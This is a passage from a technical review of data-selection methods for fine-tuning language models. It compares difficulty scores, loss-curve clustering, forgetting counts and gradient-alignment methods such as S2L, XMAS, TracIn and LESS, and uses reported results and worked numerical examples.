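The divergence is zero when the subset has the same mixture of clusters as the full dataset. If the dataset splits evenly between two clusters and the subset splits 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.10 with natural logarithms, out of a maximum of 0.69.

Random subsets had the lowest divergence for every dataset, model and budget. The rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, so subsets that had lost more coverage did worse. These figures probably overstate the effect of coverage, because each correlation combines all the budgets. A 1% subset has a higher divergence than a 75% subset just because small samples are uneven, and it also trains a worse model because it is small. Some negative correlation would therefore appear even if coverage made no difference. Pandia and colleagues leave the question of cause to future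 work.

Their next experiment is more informative. They set the number of clusters equal to the number of examples they wanted, then picked one example at random from each cluster. On the three question sets, this did about as well as random selection, and accuracy rose more steadily with the budget. They then picked the example with the highest perplexity from each cluster instead, which adds difficulty while keeping coverage roughly the same. This brought no noticeable gain and did worse with small budgets.

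Random selection should do worse when a dataset mixes many kinds of task, since a small random sample can miss some of them. Pandia and colleagues tested this on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a broad instruction-tuning dataset. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B and evaluated it on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), BBH (hard reasoning problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The table gives scores in per cent for subsets of 1% and 25%.

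| Selection | MMLU, 1% | MMLU, 25% | BBH, 1% | BBH, 25% | HumanEval, 1% | HumanEval, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest perplexity | 61.6 | 61.7 | 11.5 | 48.3 | 6.5 | 31.4 |
| Highest VoG | 61.0 | 61.2 | 45.7 | 48.3 | 30.5 | 32.3 |
| Random | 60.9 | 61.7 | 47.4 | 48.2 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
| One from each cluster | 61.6 | 62.6 | 48.6 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 40.2 |

Training on all 50,000 examples gave 62.2, 48.5 and 45.9. The clearest result is that training on the 500 examples with the highest perplexity, a 1% budget, left the model almost unable to do BBH or HumanEval. The advantage of clustering over random selection is much less certain. Averaged over the five budgets, it is below one point on each test. Random selection scored 36.5% on HumanEval with a 5% budget, 31.1% with 10% and 36.4% with 15%, so differences of a few points may be chance.

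Most difficulty scores also take a lot of compute. Perplexity needs one forward pass over the data, while confidence, variability and VoG need a full training run on the whole dataset, which takes nine times as much compute. PVI needs two such runs.

### Difficulty and the size of the dataset

Pandia and colleagues always took the hardest examples available. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared separate bands of difficulty and found that the best band depends on how many examples there are.

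The researchers used worked solutions to mathematics problems from the OpenMath collection and mostly measured difficulty by solution length. They grouped the solutions into seven bands, the shortest under 1,000 tokens and the longest between 16,000 and 20,000. From each band they drew training sets of 1,000 to 128,000 examples, and they fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, for one epoch. For a given number of examples, accuracy rose with difficulty, peaked and then fell. The peak moved towards harder problems as the number of examples grew.

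Length is a questionable measure of difficulty because 1,000 long solutions contain many times more text than 1,000 short ones. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with two other measures. When they used the smaller model's loss before fine-tuning, the best band moved from 0.6–0.8 in small training sets to 1.2–1.4 in large ones. When they used the failure rate of a much stronger model over 32 attempts, the best band moved from 0–25% to 25–50%. The hardest band by loss, 1.8–2.2, was never the best.

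A simpler test on a different collection of about 94,000 problems is consistent with this. Removing the hardest 10% helped when the training set was small and hurt when it was large, while removing the easiest 10% helped only when it was large.

Liu and colleagues explain the pattern with a standard bound from learning theory. For n training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ:

test loss ≤ training loss + C · √[(KL + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln n + 8) / (2n − 1)] + C · TV

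C is the largest possible loss. KL measures how far fine-tuning moved the model from its pretrained state. TV measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources with nothing in common. The square-root term is the generalisation gap, the extra loss due to learning from a limited sample, and it shrinks as n grows. The TV term is the extrapolation gap, the extra loss due to training on one kind of problem and testing on another, and more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

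In this example with invented numbers, the best difficulty rises with the number of training examples, n. Suppose easy data have a generalisation gap of 20/√n and an extrapolation gap of 0.5, because the test contains harder problems. Hard data have gaps of 60/√n and 0.1. With 1,000 examples, the gaps add up to 1.13 for easy data and 2.00 for hard data. With 100,000 examples, they add up to 0.56 and 0.29. The totals are equal at 10,000 examples, and hard data are better above that.

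The explanation depends on the assumption that harder data push the model further from its starting point and so increase KL. The bound doesn't imply this, and Liu and colleagues describe their use of it as interpretive. Their better evidence comes from computer-generated arithmetic problems, where they could set the exact number of steps. Training on easy problems improved results on easy test problems and lowered them on harder ones. Training on a small set of very hard problems lowered results at every difficulty level, even though the training loss had converged. With more data, training on hard problems began to improve results on hard test problems.

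A rule based on dataset size alone would still fail. In one comparison, Liu and colleagues divided each of three collections into easy, medium and hard thirds. The medium third was best for the collection of 94,000 problems, but the easy third was best for a larger sample of 200,000 from OpenMath, probably because "easy" meant something different in each collection. Difficulty also depends on the model. The stronger of the two Qwen models benefited from a wider range of problems than the weaker one.

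### Training on answers the model already finds likely

GRAPE, a method by Zhang and colleagues, seems to follow the opposite advice. For each prompt, it keeps the most probable of several responses, which *LARK* (2026) shows is the one with the lowest mean token loss. In a test with 350,400 prompts and about a million responses, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 35.9 with GRAPE, 32.8 with a random response to each prompt, and 34.2 with all the responses. The least probable responses hurt performance.

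GRAPE keeps every prompt, including the hard ones, so the conflict is smaller than it looks, as with learnability. But its success shows that a high loss can come from an unfamiliar writing style, which teaches the model nothing useful about the task.

Low loss is useful only up to a point. The responses most familiar to a model are those it could have written itself. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers from an already fine-tuned copy of the same model, it scored 29.4 on average, compared with 36.8 when trained on the original answers. They attribute the drop to a lack of variety.

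GRAPE can also fail on long reasoning. Just, Ko and Jia (2025), in *The Signal is in the Steps*, tested its rule on correct solutions of more than 12,000 tokens, written by three different models. The rule worked when all the candidates came from one model. Training on the most probable third of one model's solutions gave the student model an average of 38.2% on mathematics tests, compared with 32.0% for the least probable third and 35.3% with no training. When they mixed solutions from all three models, the rule no longer worked. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 63.2% with the most probable solutions and 65.1% with random ones.

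Just and colleagues think the problem is scoring a solution as a whole. A long solution can be easy to predict, even if its individual steps are poor, because the model predicts most of it from a lot of earlier text. When they scored each step given only the prompt and a few preceding steps, the same student reached 72.6%. Averaging the loss over thousands of tokens apparently hides which parts of a solution are hard.

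### The middle of the range

If easy examples teach little and the hardest ones do harm, the obvious compromise is to train on those in between. *ZPD Detector* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases a method on this idea. The name refers to the zone of proximal development, a term from educational psychology for tasks that a learner can do with some help.

The method starts from each example's mean token loss and adjusts it if the model answered wrongly. Any wrong answer with a below-average loss moves up to the average, because confident mistakes would otherwise look easy. The method then rescales this difficulty to a value b and estimates a single ability θ for the model from its right and wrong answers. A formula from educational testing, the Rasch model, gives the probability of a correct answer:

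p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

score = p(1 − p)

The score is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half. If the difficulty b is 2 above or below θ, the score is 0.10. Since θ is the same for every example, the score ranks examples by how close b is to θ. The Rasch model only determines where the middle of the band lies. An example with a wrong answer and a medium loss gets a top score, just like a good example with the same loss.

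Yang and colleagues selected 1% to 15% of the training data in tests on medical questions, GSM8K and artificial questions about farming. In 24 comparisons using Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, their method never scored below random selection, but its median lead was only 0.6 points, and the standard error on a test the size of GSM8K is about one point. The largest lead was on GSM8K with 15% of the data, where Llama scored 69.5%, compared with 64.9% for random selection and 69.3% for the full dataset. Selecting by perplexity was far riskier. When trained on 5% of the medical data, a third model, Mistral 7B, scored 21.6% with perplexity selection and 45.3% with random selection, compared with 40.3% without any training.

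Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, apply the idea to single tokens. Their method, TrimSFT, computes the gap Δ between the model's raw score for the correct token and its score for the strongest competitor. It then multiplies the token's loss by a weight:

w = exp(−(Δ − m)² / 2τ²), with m = 1.5 and τ = 0.8

A gap of 1.5, where the correct token is already 4.5 times as probable as the most probable alternative, gets the full weight of 1. A gap of 0, where the two are equally likely, gets 0.17, and a gap of −1 gets less than 0.01. So the "middle" consists mainly of tokens that the model already predicts correctly, but without high confidence.

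Jia and colleagues trained six models on 20,000 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 14.6% on five tests before training, 15.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.8% after TrimSFT. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which weights each token by its probability and so favours easy tokens, raised the average to 29.3%. A method that favours hard tokens lowered it from 14.6% to 3.3%.

They also trimmed only the hard tokens or only the easy ones. With m = 3 and τ = 1, the model solved 66.0% of the problems in the standard test MATH500 when both were trimmed, 64.3% when only hard tokens were, and 40.9% when only easy tokens were. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 40.0%, so nearly all of the gain on this test came from reducing the weight of hard tokens. Trimming easy tokens helped mainly on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, where the model solved few regardless.

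### Hard batches and forgetting

Fine-tuning can damage abilities the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, derive a link between forgetting and hard data. If L is the mean loss of the current batch, the loss on old tasks rises in one step by at most

C₁ · η · √L + C₂ · η² · L

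where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The proof begins with a fact that also underlies the case for hard examples, namely that a step with a large gradient can change the model's behaviour on anything else. The rise in old-task loss is therefore limited by η times the length of the batch gradient, plus a smaller squared term. That gradient depends in turn on the error p − y. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, shows that the sum of the absolute entries of p − y is at most √(2 × loss). Replacing the gradient with a multiple of √L gives the bound.

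For a token with a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, the absolute errors add up to 1.0, and the inequality's upper bound is 1.18. At a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.0, the errors add up to 1.9, and the bound is 2.45. The sum can't exceed 2, but √L keeps growing, so the bound is loosest for the hardest tokens. Prashant and colleagues don't claim that it is tight.

They use it to set the learning rate. Their schedule, FINCH, makes η proportional to 1/√L, so a batch with a loss of 4 gets half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1. All tokens keep their normal weight within the batch. This matters when the hard tokens are the whole point of training. In one task, the model had to learn facts about invented authors, which it could not have known. Qwen3-4B gave these results, with the change in general ability averaged over four standard tests:

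| Method | Accuracy on the new facts (%) | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.5 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, small learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 |
| DFT | 55.8 | −1.1 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 |

DFT worked well on mathematics, but models trained with it learned almost nothing here. FINCH reduced the total loss of general ability from 61.9 points to 3.9 over three tasks and two models.

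The experiments support the schedule more than they support the theory. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but the models were trained with AdamW, which already rescales large gradients. FINCH also uses a running average of the batch losses, which mostly falls during training, so the steps start small and get larger. This pattern may be why the schedule works, whether or not individual hard examples cause the forgetting.

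### Size, noise and coverage

Dataset size explains a good part of the disagreement. A small set of hard examples was a poor choice in the experiments of both Liu and colleagues and Pandia and colleagues. Giving hard tokens less weight may also help less as the dataset grows. On the artificial arithmetic problems, Liu and colleagues found that DFT beat ordinary fine-tuning when the data were hard and scarce, but ordinary fine-tuning overtook it as the dataset grew. Jia and colleagues trained on only 20,000 problems, so TrimSFT's lead might also shrink with more data.

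Noise is only part of the reason the examples ranked most difficult are so often harmful. Just and colleagues used only solutions with correct final answers, but training on the least probable third still left the model worse than before. Liu and colleagues used a program to generate both arithmetic problems and their solutions, and training on a small set of the hardest problems still harmed the model.

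Coverage matters most when the budget is small and the data are varied. It can't explain the results of GRAPE or TrimSFT, which keep every prompt and change only the responses or token weights. Those results depend on whether the model can learn from a given response, which varies with the model and the task. Familiar wording helps when the model has already learned most of the mathematics, but the model can learn new facts only from tokens to which it assigns low probability.

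Developers therefore have to tune the difficulty of the examples they train on. Liu and colleagues describe finding the best level efficiently as an open problem, so for now developers need to do trial runs on several difficulty bands and compare each with a random subset of the same size.

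## The shape of the loss curve: slow learning, noise and forgetting

A high loss can mean that the model needs more training on an example, or that the example's answer is wrong. In the invented case, example C (hard but sound) and example D (the wrong answer) both start with a loss of 3.00. By checkpoint 1 their losses have changed by −0.10 and +0.05, so the two still look alike. By checkpoint 3 the losses are 0.9 apart.

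The drop in loss from the first checkpoint to the last also separates C from D, but it doesn't show that C's loss falls faster as training continues. C's loss falls by 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 over the three intervals, while B's falls by 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. The full curve can also show that the model learned an example and then forgot it, which the first and last checkpoints alone would not show.

### Confidence and variability

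Researchers first studied such curves in classifiers, where every example has one correct label. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, reduced each curve to two numbers. Let pₑ be the probability that the model gives to the correct label after epoch e, out of E epochs:

confidence = (1/E) · Σₑ pₑ

variability = √[(1/E) · Σₑ (pₑ − confidence)²]

These numbers place each example on a map with three regions. Easy-to-learn examples have high confidence and low variability, hard-to-learn examples have low confidence and low variability, and ambiguous examples have high variability.

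The researchers trained RoBERTa-large, a text classifier, on one third of a dataset at a time to find out what each region contributes. The table shows accuracy on WinoGrande, where the model chooses which of two words fills a gap in a sentence, and on WSC, a similar test from a separate source.

| Training data | WinoGrande (%) | WSC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
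| Easy to learn (highest confidence) | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| Hard to learn | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| Ambiguous | 78.7 | 87.6 |

Training on the ambiguous third even beat training on the full dataset on the outside test. But when the researchers kept only the most ambiguous 17% or less, the model did no better than guessing, while random subsets of the same size still worked. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous examples with easy ones fixed this. Variability has worked less well with language models, where Pandia and colleagues found that selecting examples by it did not reliably beat random selection.

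Swayamdipta and colleagues suspected that many hard-to-learn examples had wrong labels. They flipped the labels of 1% of the WinoGrande training examples and retrained the model, and the flipped examples moved towards low confidence. In a small test, a simple classifier that used only confidence separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly. But the researchers had flipped only easy-to-learn examples, and most of the unflipped ones were probably easy too. The test therefore shows that confidence can be used to separate D from A, which is much easier than separating D from C.

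The more useful check was on real data from SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The classifier flagged about 15,000 of its 500,000 examples. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels, and judged 76% of its flagged examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others. Low confidence is therefore a good way to choose which examples a person should check, but not a good enough reason to delete examples without checking them.

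Confidence and variability both ignore the order of the probabilities. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of 0.24, and so do probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, although the model is learning the first example and has partly forgotten the second. Measuring probability instead of loss also hides progress on hard examples. Between checkpoints 1 and 3, C's loss falls by 0.8, but its typical probability per token rises only from 0.055 to 0.12. Over those three checkpoints, C has a confidence of 0.08 and a variability of 0.03, and D has 0.05 and 0.002, so both belong in the hard-to-learn corner of the map.

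### Forgetting events

A measure that does depend on order comes from Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*. Let aₜ be 1 if the model classifies an example correctly at step t and 0 if it doesn't. A forgetting event occurs whenever

aₜ > aₜ₊₁

The sequence wrong, right, wrong, right, right contains one forgetting event. An example is unforgettable if the model learns it at some point and never gets it wrong again. If the model never learns an example, the researchers count it as forgotten infinitely often. To save compute, they checked each example only when it came up in a training batch, so they probably missed some forgetting events.

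On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 31% of the training images were unforgettable in all five runs. The researchers could remove 30% of the images, starting with the least forgotten, with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing images at random lowered accuracy quickly.

When the researchers gave 20% of the images random labels, the network forgot those images most often, and none of them was unforgettable. It also often forgot correctly labelled images with unusual features, such as a truck on a brown background. In another test, the researchers removed blocks of 5,000 images. Removing images that the network had forgotten more often usually hurt performance more, but the harm began to shrink for the most forgotten images, perhaps because some had wrong labels. A high forgetting count can therefore come from either a wrong label or unusual features, which makes it as hard to interpret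 as a high loss.

### When the answer is a long text

Neither measure applies directly to a model that writes long answers. Even for example A, which the model already knows, a typical token probability of 0.82 gives a 200-token answer a total probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. A useful confidence score therefore has to average over tokens, as Pandia and colleagues' version does. Counting forgetting events requires judging each answer clearly right or wrong. Having the model answer each prompt at every checkpoint and grading the results would allow this, but it takes much more compute than a forward pass and works only for answers that someone can check.

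Fine-tuning is also short, often one to five epochs for a language model, whereas Toneva and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 200. A model that sees an example three times can forget it at most once.

Long answers also add noise to the loss. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* deals with worked solutions of up to 91,000 tokens, and argues that the loss over a whole solution mostly reflects writing style and chance variation between tokens. Its method measures difficulty on the first 100 tokens, where the solution usually restates the problem, after adding random noise to the model's parameters. It compares the loss curves of different examples on the first 1,000 tokens. The loss on those tokens correlates strongly with the loss on the full solution, so using it is a good way to save compute. But the correlation also suggests that the loss on the first 1,000 tokens contains much of the same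 noise.

### Sampling from groups of similar curves

Curves can also be useful without a ranking. Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *SmallToLarge (S2L)*, use them to group examples, in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on the candidate pool, or on part of it, and record the loss of every example at regular intervals. The researchers used Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, and recorded losses every 500 steps.
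2. Sort the curves into clusters, usually 100, with k-means, an algorithm that puts each curve in the cluster whose average curve is closest.
3. Go through the clusters from smallest to largest. Give each one an equal share of the remaining budget and pick that many examples at random. If a cluster has fewer examples than its share, take them all.

Suppose the budget is 90 examples and the clusters contain 10, 50 and 200. S2L takes 10, 40 and 40, while a random sample would contain about 3, 17 and 69. Rare kinds of example therefore get more weight.

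The theory behind S2L is that examples with similar loss curves have similar gradients, so the model needs only some of them. Yang and colleagues assume that, near the starting point, the loss on example i is roughly a quadratic function of the change in parameters, Δ:

ℓᵢ(Δ) ≈ cᵢ + gᵢ · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHᵢΔ

Here cᵢ is the starting loss, gᵢ the starting gradient and Hᵢ the curvature, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Suppose the losses of examples i and j differ by at most e at every checkpoint. This e includes an allowance for the difference between the small model's curves and the large model's. Take two checkpoints, Δ₁ and Δ₂, and subtract the loss difference at one from the loss difference at the other. The starting losses cancel. If the curvature is at most κ and the parameters stay within a distance R of their starting point, this leaves

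|(gᵢ − gⱼ) · (Δ₁ − Δ₂)| ≤ 2e + 2κR²

Yang and colleagues then divide by d, the smallest allowed distance between the two checkpoints, and conclude that

‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖ ≤ (2e + 2κR²) / d

This last step doesn't follow, because the first inequality limits only the part of the gradient difference that points along the model's path. The gradients could differ by any amount in other directions.

The loss curves of examples B and E, for instance, are never more than 0.10 apart, but their gradients at checkpoint 1 are (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). If the parameters then move by (−0.25, −0.5), both losses fall by about 0.5, which matches the table. S2L would probably put B and E in the same cluster, although only B helps with the target. Recording more checkpoints covers more directions, but a few dozen can't cover every direction in a model with millions or billions of parameters.

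The experiments support S2L better than the proof does. Yang and colleagues used S2L to select 50,000 of the 262,040 mathematics problems in MathInstruct, then fine-tuned Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, on them. The model averaged 57.3% on six tests, compared with 54.1% for a random selection, 48.7% for examples chosen by their drop in loss and 57.7% for the full dataset. Every run had the same number of training steps, so S2L reduced the data needed but not the training compute. The model saw each selected problem about 16 times, compared with three times when it trained on the full dataset.

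In a second comparison, the researchers kept the number of epochs fixed, so using half the data halved the amount of training. Phi-3-mini did as well as with the full dataset (65.4% against 65.2%), while Llama-2-7B did slightly worse (48.2% against 50.4%). The researchers don't report results for a random half here, but they do for summaries of radiology reports. In that test, about half the data, selected by S2L, roughly matched or beat the full dataset on three measures, while a random selection of the same size did worse than the full dataset on all three.

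S2L did less well in an outside test by Zhang and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for their own method, with a pool of about a million responses. It scored lower than choosing a random response to each prompt for Llama 3.1 8B (31.7 against 32.8) and Qwen2.5-7B (44.7 against 46.1), and higher for Mistral 7B (29.6 against 28.1). The random baseline had an advantage because it kept every prompt, while S2L could drop some. Mistral was also the only model for which the researchers recorded the loss curves on the model itself instead of on a smaller one.

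S2L improves coverage but does not remove noise. It would probably put C and D in different clusters, since their curves end far apart, but it would sample from both. If the wrong answers form a small cluster of flat, high curves, S2L picks a larger share of them than random selection would.

### How fast gradients shrink

GradFiltering tries to keep examples that the model learns quickly and consistently. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, fine-tune GPT-2 with five separate add-ons. They use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original model and trains only a small set of extra parameters. For each example, G₁ and G₂ are the average gradient sizes across the five add-ons at epochs 1 and 2, and V₂ is the variance of the five sizes at epoch 2:

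score = (G₁ − G₂) / (G₁ + ε) · 1 / (V₂ + ε)

The constant ε only prevents division by zero. If an example's average gradient size falls from 1.0 to 0.6 with a variance of 0.04, it scores 10. If the add-ons differ more and the variance is 0.16, it scores 2.5.

The researchers trained two sizes of LLaMA-2 on selections of 5%, 10% and 15% of Alpaca, and of a version of Alpaca with answers written by GPT-4. Two language models compared each resulting model with one trained on the full dataset, using 298 prompts. The published score is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so 1.00 means wins and losses were equal.

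In 19 of 24 settings, GradFiltering matched or beat both random selection and Superfiltering, an earlier GPT-2 method that doesn't fine-tune the scorer. For the smaller model with all parameters trained on 10% of Alpaca, GradFiltering scored 1.16, Superfiltering 1.08 and random selection 0.95. Other margins were tiny. With the larger model, the two methods scored 1.10 and 1.09, and a difference of 0.01 is a net gain of about three prompts. Human judges also compared the larger model trained on 10% of each dataset with its full-data version, and the result was close to a tie, which is good for a tenth of the data. The 10% version won 44 comparisons and lost 37 for Alpaca, and won 49 and lost 43 for the GPT-4 version.

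Dividing by G₁ is meant to stop the size of the gradient from affecting the score, but the score still depends on it through the variance. Halving all of an example's gradients would leave the relative drop unchanged but cut the variance to a quarter, making the score about four times as high. The method may therefore favour examples with small gradients, which tend to be those the model already knows and those with long answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the suspicion that it favours easy data, and point to the better answers as evidence against it. They also show that training loss falls faster on their selection, but this would happen with easy data too.

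Gradient size also changes slowly when the model starts learning a hard example. For a token with probability p, the gradient depends on the error, 1 − p. Going by typical token probabilities, B's error falls by 24% between checkpoints 1 and 2, C's by 2% and D's by 0.5%. So C would get a low score even though its loss has started to fall. Yuan and colleagues list as limitations that the score relies on early signals and ignores the gradient's direction.

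### Curves of image-text attention

*Data Selection for Fine-tuning Vision Language Models via Cross Modal Alignment Trajectories* (2025), by Naharas, Nguyen and colleagues, applies the clustering idea to models that answer questions about images. In these models, attention weights determine how much each text token draws on each part of the image. The paper's method, XMAS, adds up these weights across layers to form one matrix for each example, then sums the matrix's five largest singular values, which measure the strength of its main patterns.

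XMAS records this sum, σ, at seven checkpoints while a small model trains for one epoch. It sorts the curves into 1,000 clusters and takes equal numbers from each, as S2L does. Within a cluster it doesn't choose at random but picks the examples with the least movement:

instability = Σⱼ |σⱼ − σⱼ₋₁|

With 10% of LLaVA-665k, a collection of 665,000 examples, this choice gave 95.4% of the full dataset's performance, while random picks from the same clusters gave 94.1%. With half the collection, a seven-billion-parameter model matched its full-data performance on ten tests. The whole process, including training the small model, was 1.2 times as fast as training on everything. On a second dataset, Vision-Flan, 15% of the examples were enough to match full-data performance. The ICML 2026 version of the paper reports that XMAS consistently beat ten other methods across four target models.

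As with S2L, the theory behind XMAS is weaker than its results, because the main proof covers a single-layer transformer with a squared-error loss. Attention weights also don't directly show whether an answer is right, so XMAS can remove repetition but may keep wrong answers.

### Early and late readings

Stopping at checkpoint 1 takes a third of the training needed to reach checkpoint 3, but makes mistakes about C and D more likely. Suppose chance effects, such as the order of the data, shift each loss with a standard deviation of 0.1. The gap between C and D then has a standard deviation of 0.14. At checkpoint 1 the expected gap is 0.15, so about one run in seven would put the wrong answer ahead of the sound one. At checkpoint 3 the gap is more than six standard deviations, so this would almost never happen.

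Early recordings work better for grouping examples. When Yang and colleagues limited S2L to four recordings per example, recordings taken close together worked well whether they came from early, middle or late in training, and better than four spread over the whole run. In XMAS, results were about two points worse with one checkpoint than with seven, and about one point worse with three. Eleven checkpoints also did worse than seven, so more don't always help. Toneva and colleagues found that their ranking by forgetting was reasonably close to the final one after 25 of 200 epochs, and very stable after 75.

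*Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* aims to get the contrast between examples that appears late in training without training for that long. It argues that losses change so little during fine-tuning that examples are hard to tell apart. The method starts from a fine-tuned model and moves its parameters further in the direction that fine-tuning changed them, with some noise, until the loss is about three times as high. This widens the differences in loss between examples, and the complete method beat other selection methods by up to 1.7%. But a loss measured after this step shows how an example reacts when the parameters overshoot, which may not be how it would behave with more training.

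Waiting too long is also a problem, because the model eventually memorises D and D's loss falls too. The best time to compare C and D is after the model has started to learn C but before it memorises D, and a developer can't know in advance when that will be.

Even a loss that rises throughout training doesn't prove that an answer is wrong. Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, tracked classifiers on sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled. With LoRA, the loss rose on the pairs that people disagreed about most, by about 0.17 on average for one RoBERTa model. When Steele trained all of the model's parameters instead, the loss on those pairs fell. Training on the full spread of human votes rather than the majority label didn't stop the rise under LoRA, so unreliable labels were probably not the main cause. A curve like D's could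 therefore belong to a sound but debatable example that a small add-on like LoRA's has trouble fitting.

*Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) treats examples that the model keeps getting wrong as failures of learning, not as noise, and sorts them into five types, each with its own remedy. But assuming that all such examples are correct is as risky as assuming that they are all wrong. A developer can decide early about examples like A, whose loss is already low, and B and E, whose losses are falling fast. For C and D, it is safer to keep recording the losses or have a person read the answers.

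## Alignment with a target: which way an example's gradient pushes

Gradients can separate examples B and E in the invented case, although loss curves can't. Training on B moves the parameters in a direction that also lowers the loss on the target set, while training on E leaves that loss unchanged. An alignment score compares the direction of each candidate's gradient with that of the target's.

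### The effect of one step

Let L(θ) be the average loss on the target set, G its gradient, and g the gradient of a candidate example. A training step of size r on the candidate moves the parameters from θ to θ − r·g. Over a short distance the target loss changes in nearly a straight line, so the change is roughly the slope, G, times the movement, −r·g:

L(θ − r·g) − L(θ) ≈ −r · (G · g)

The inner product G · g multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. At checkpoint 1 the target gradient is (1, 0) and B's gradient is (0.8, 0.6), so their inner product is 0.8, and a step on B with r = 0.1 lowers the target loss by about 0.08. D's inner product is −1.2, so the same step on D raises the target loss by 0.12. E's inner product is 0, so a step on E leaves the target loss unchanged. The derivation works for any objective that has a gradient, including those used in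 reinforcement learning, and for any target set, including one made of safe answers.

The approximation leaves out the curvature H of the target loss, which adds a term of ½r² · gᵀHg. Suppose the curvature is 1 in every direction. With r = 0.1, a step on C lowers the target loss by 0.079, close to the predicted 0.090. With r = 1, a step on B still lowers it by 0.3, but a step on C raises it by 0.225 because C's gradient, though it points the right way, is so large that the step overshoots.

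### From one step to a whole run

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) extends this result from one step to a whole training run. Its method, TracIn, defines the influence of a training example z on a test example z′ as the total fall in the loss on z′ over all the steps that used z. If every step uses one example, the influences of all the training examples add up exactly to the total fall in the loss on z′.

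Measuring this directly would mean evaluating the test example after every step. TracIn uses the first-order estimate instead, and computes it only at saved checkpoints:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ · [∇ℓ(z; θᵢ) · ∇ℓ(z′; θᵢ)]

Here θᵢ is the model at checkpoint i and ηᵢ is the learning rate around that time. If the inner products at three checkpoints are 0.8, 0.5 and −0.1, and the learning rates are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the influence is 0.08 + 0.05 − 0.005 = 0.125. In a batch of b examples, each example's influence is divided by b, which doesn't affect the ranking.

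The formula also applies to examples the model never trained on. For these, it estimates the effect training would have had at each checkpoint, which is what a developer needs to know when selecting data.

Garima and colleagues checked the first-order estimate on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The predicted and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978. This supports the estimate for single steps, but it doesn't test whether the sum of these estimates predicts the result of retraining. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that real training rarely uses one example at a time or plain gradient descent.

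In their main test, Garima and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 and ranked every image by its influence on itself. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for two older methods. The inner product of a gradient with itself is its squared length, so this test shows that large gradients indicate wrong labels, which is a result about challenge, not alignment.

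The scores also depend on the choice of checkpoints. The mislabelled images that ranked highest at the 30th checkpoint included more deer and frogs, while those at the 150th included more trucks, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. Checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly gave better estimates, because gradients near the end of training are small and carry less information.

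### LESS

LESS (low-rank gradient similarity search) adapts TracIn to choosing fine-tuning data. Xia and colleagues carry it out in six steps:

1. Do a warm-up run on a random 5% of the pool, training only a LoRA add-on, and save four checkpoints.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient of every candidate and convert it into the step that the Adam optimiser would take.
3. Compress each of these steps by random projection, which multiplies it by a random matrix of 1s and −1s.
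4. Compute the gradients of the target examples, compress them with the same matrix, and average them within each subtask, such as each language in a multilingual test.
5. Score each candidate by its cosine similarity with each subtask, weighted by the learning rate and added up over the checkpoints. Keep the highest of its subtask scores.
6. Select the 5% of candidates with the highest scores and fine-tune the original model on them.

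As a formula, with Gᵢⱼ for the gradient of subtask j at checkpoint i and Γᵢ(z) for the Adam step on candidate z:

score(z) = maxⱼ Σᵢ ηᵢ · cos(Gᵢⱼ, Γᵢ(z))

The Adam correction in step 2 can change a candidate's direction because it divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's typical recent size. Suppose recent gradients have been three times as large for the second parameter as for the first. B's gradient of (0.8, 0.6) then becomes a step proportional to (0.8, 0.2), and its cosine with the target gradient rises from 0.80 to 0.97. Adam also mixes in earlier gradients, so part of the step is the same for every candidate.

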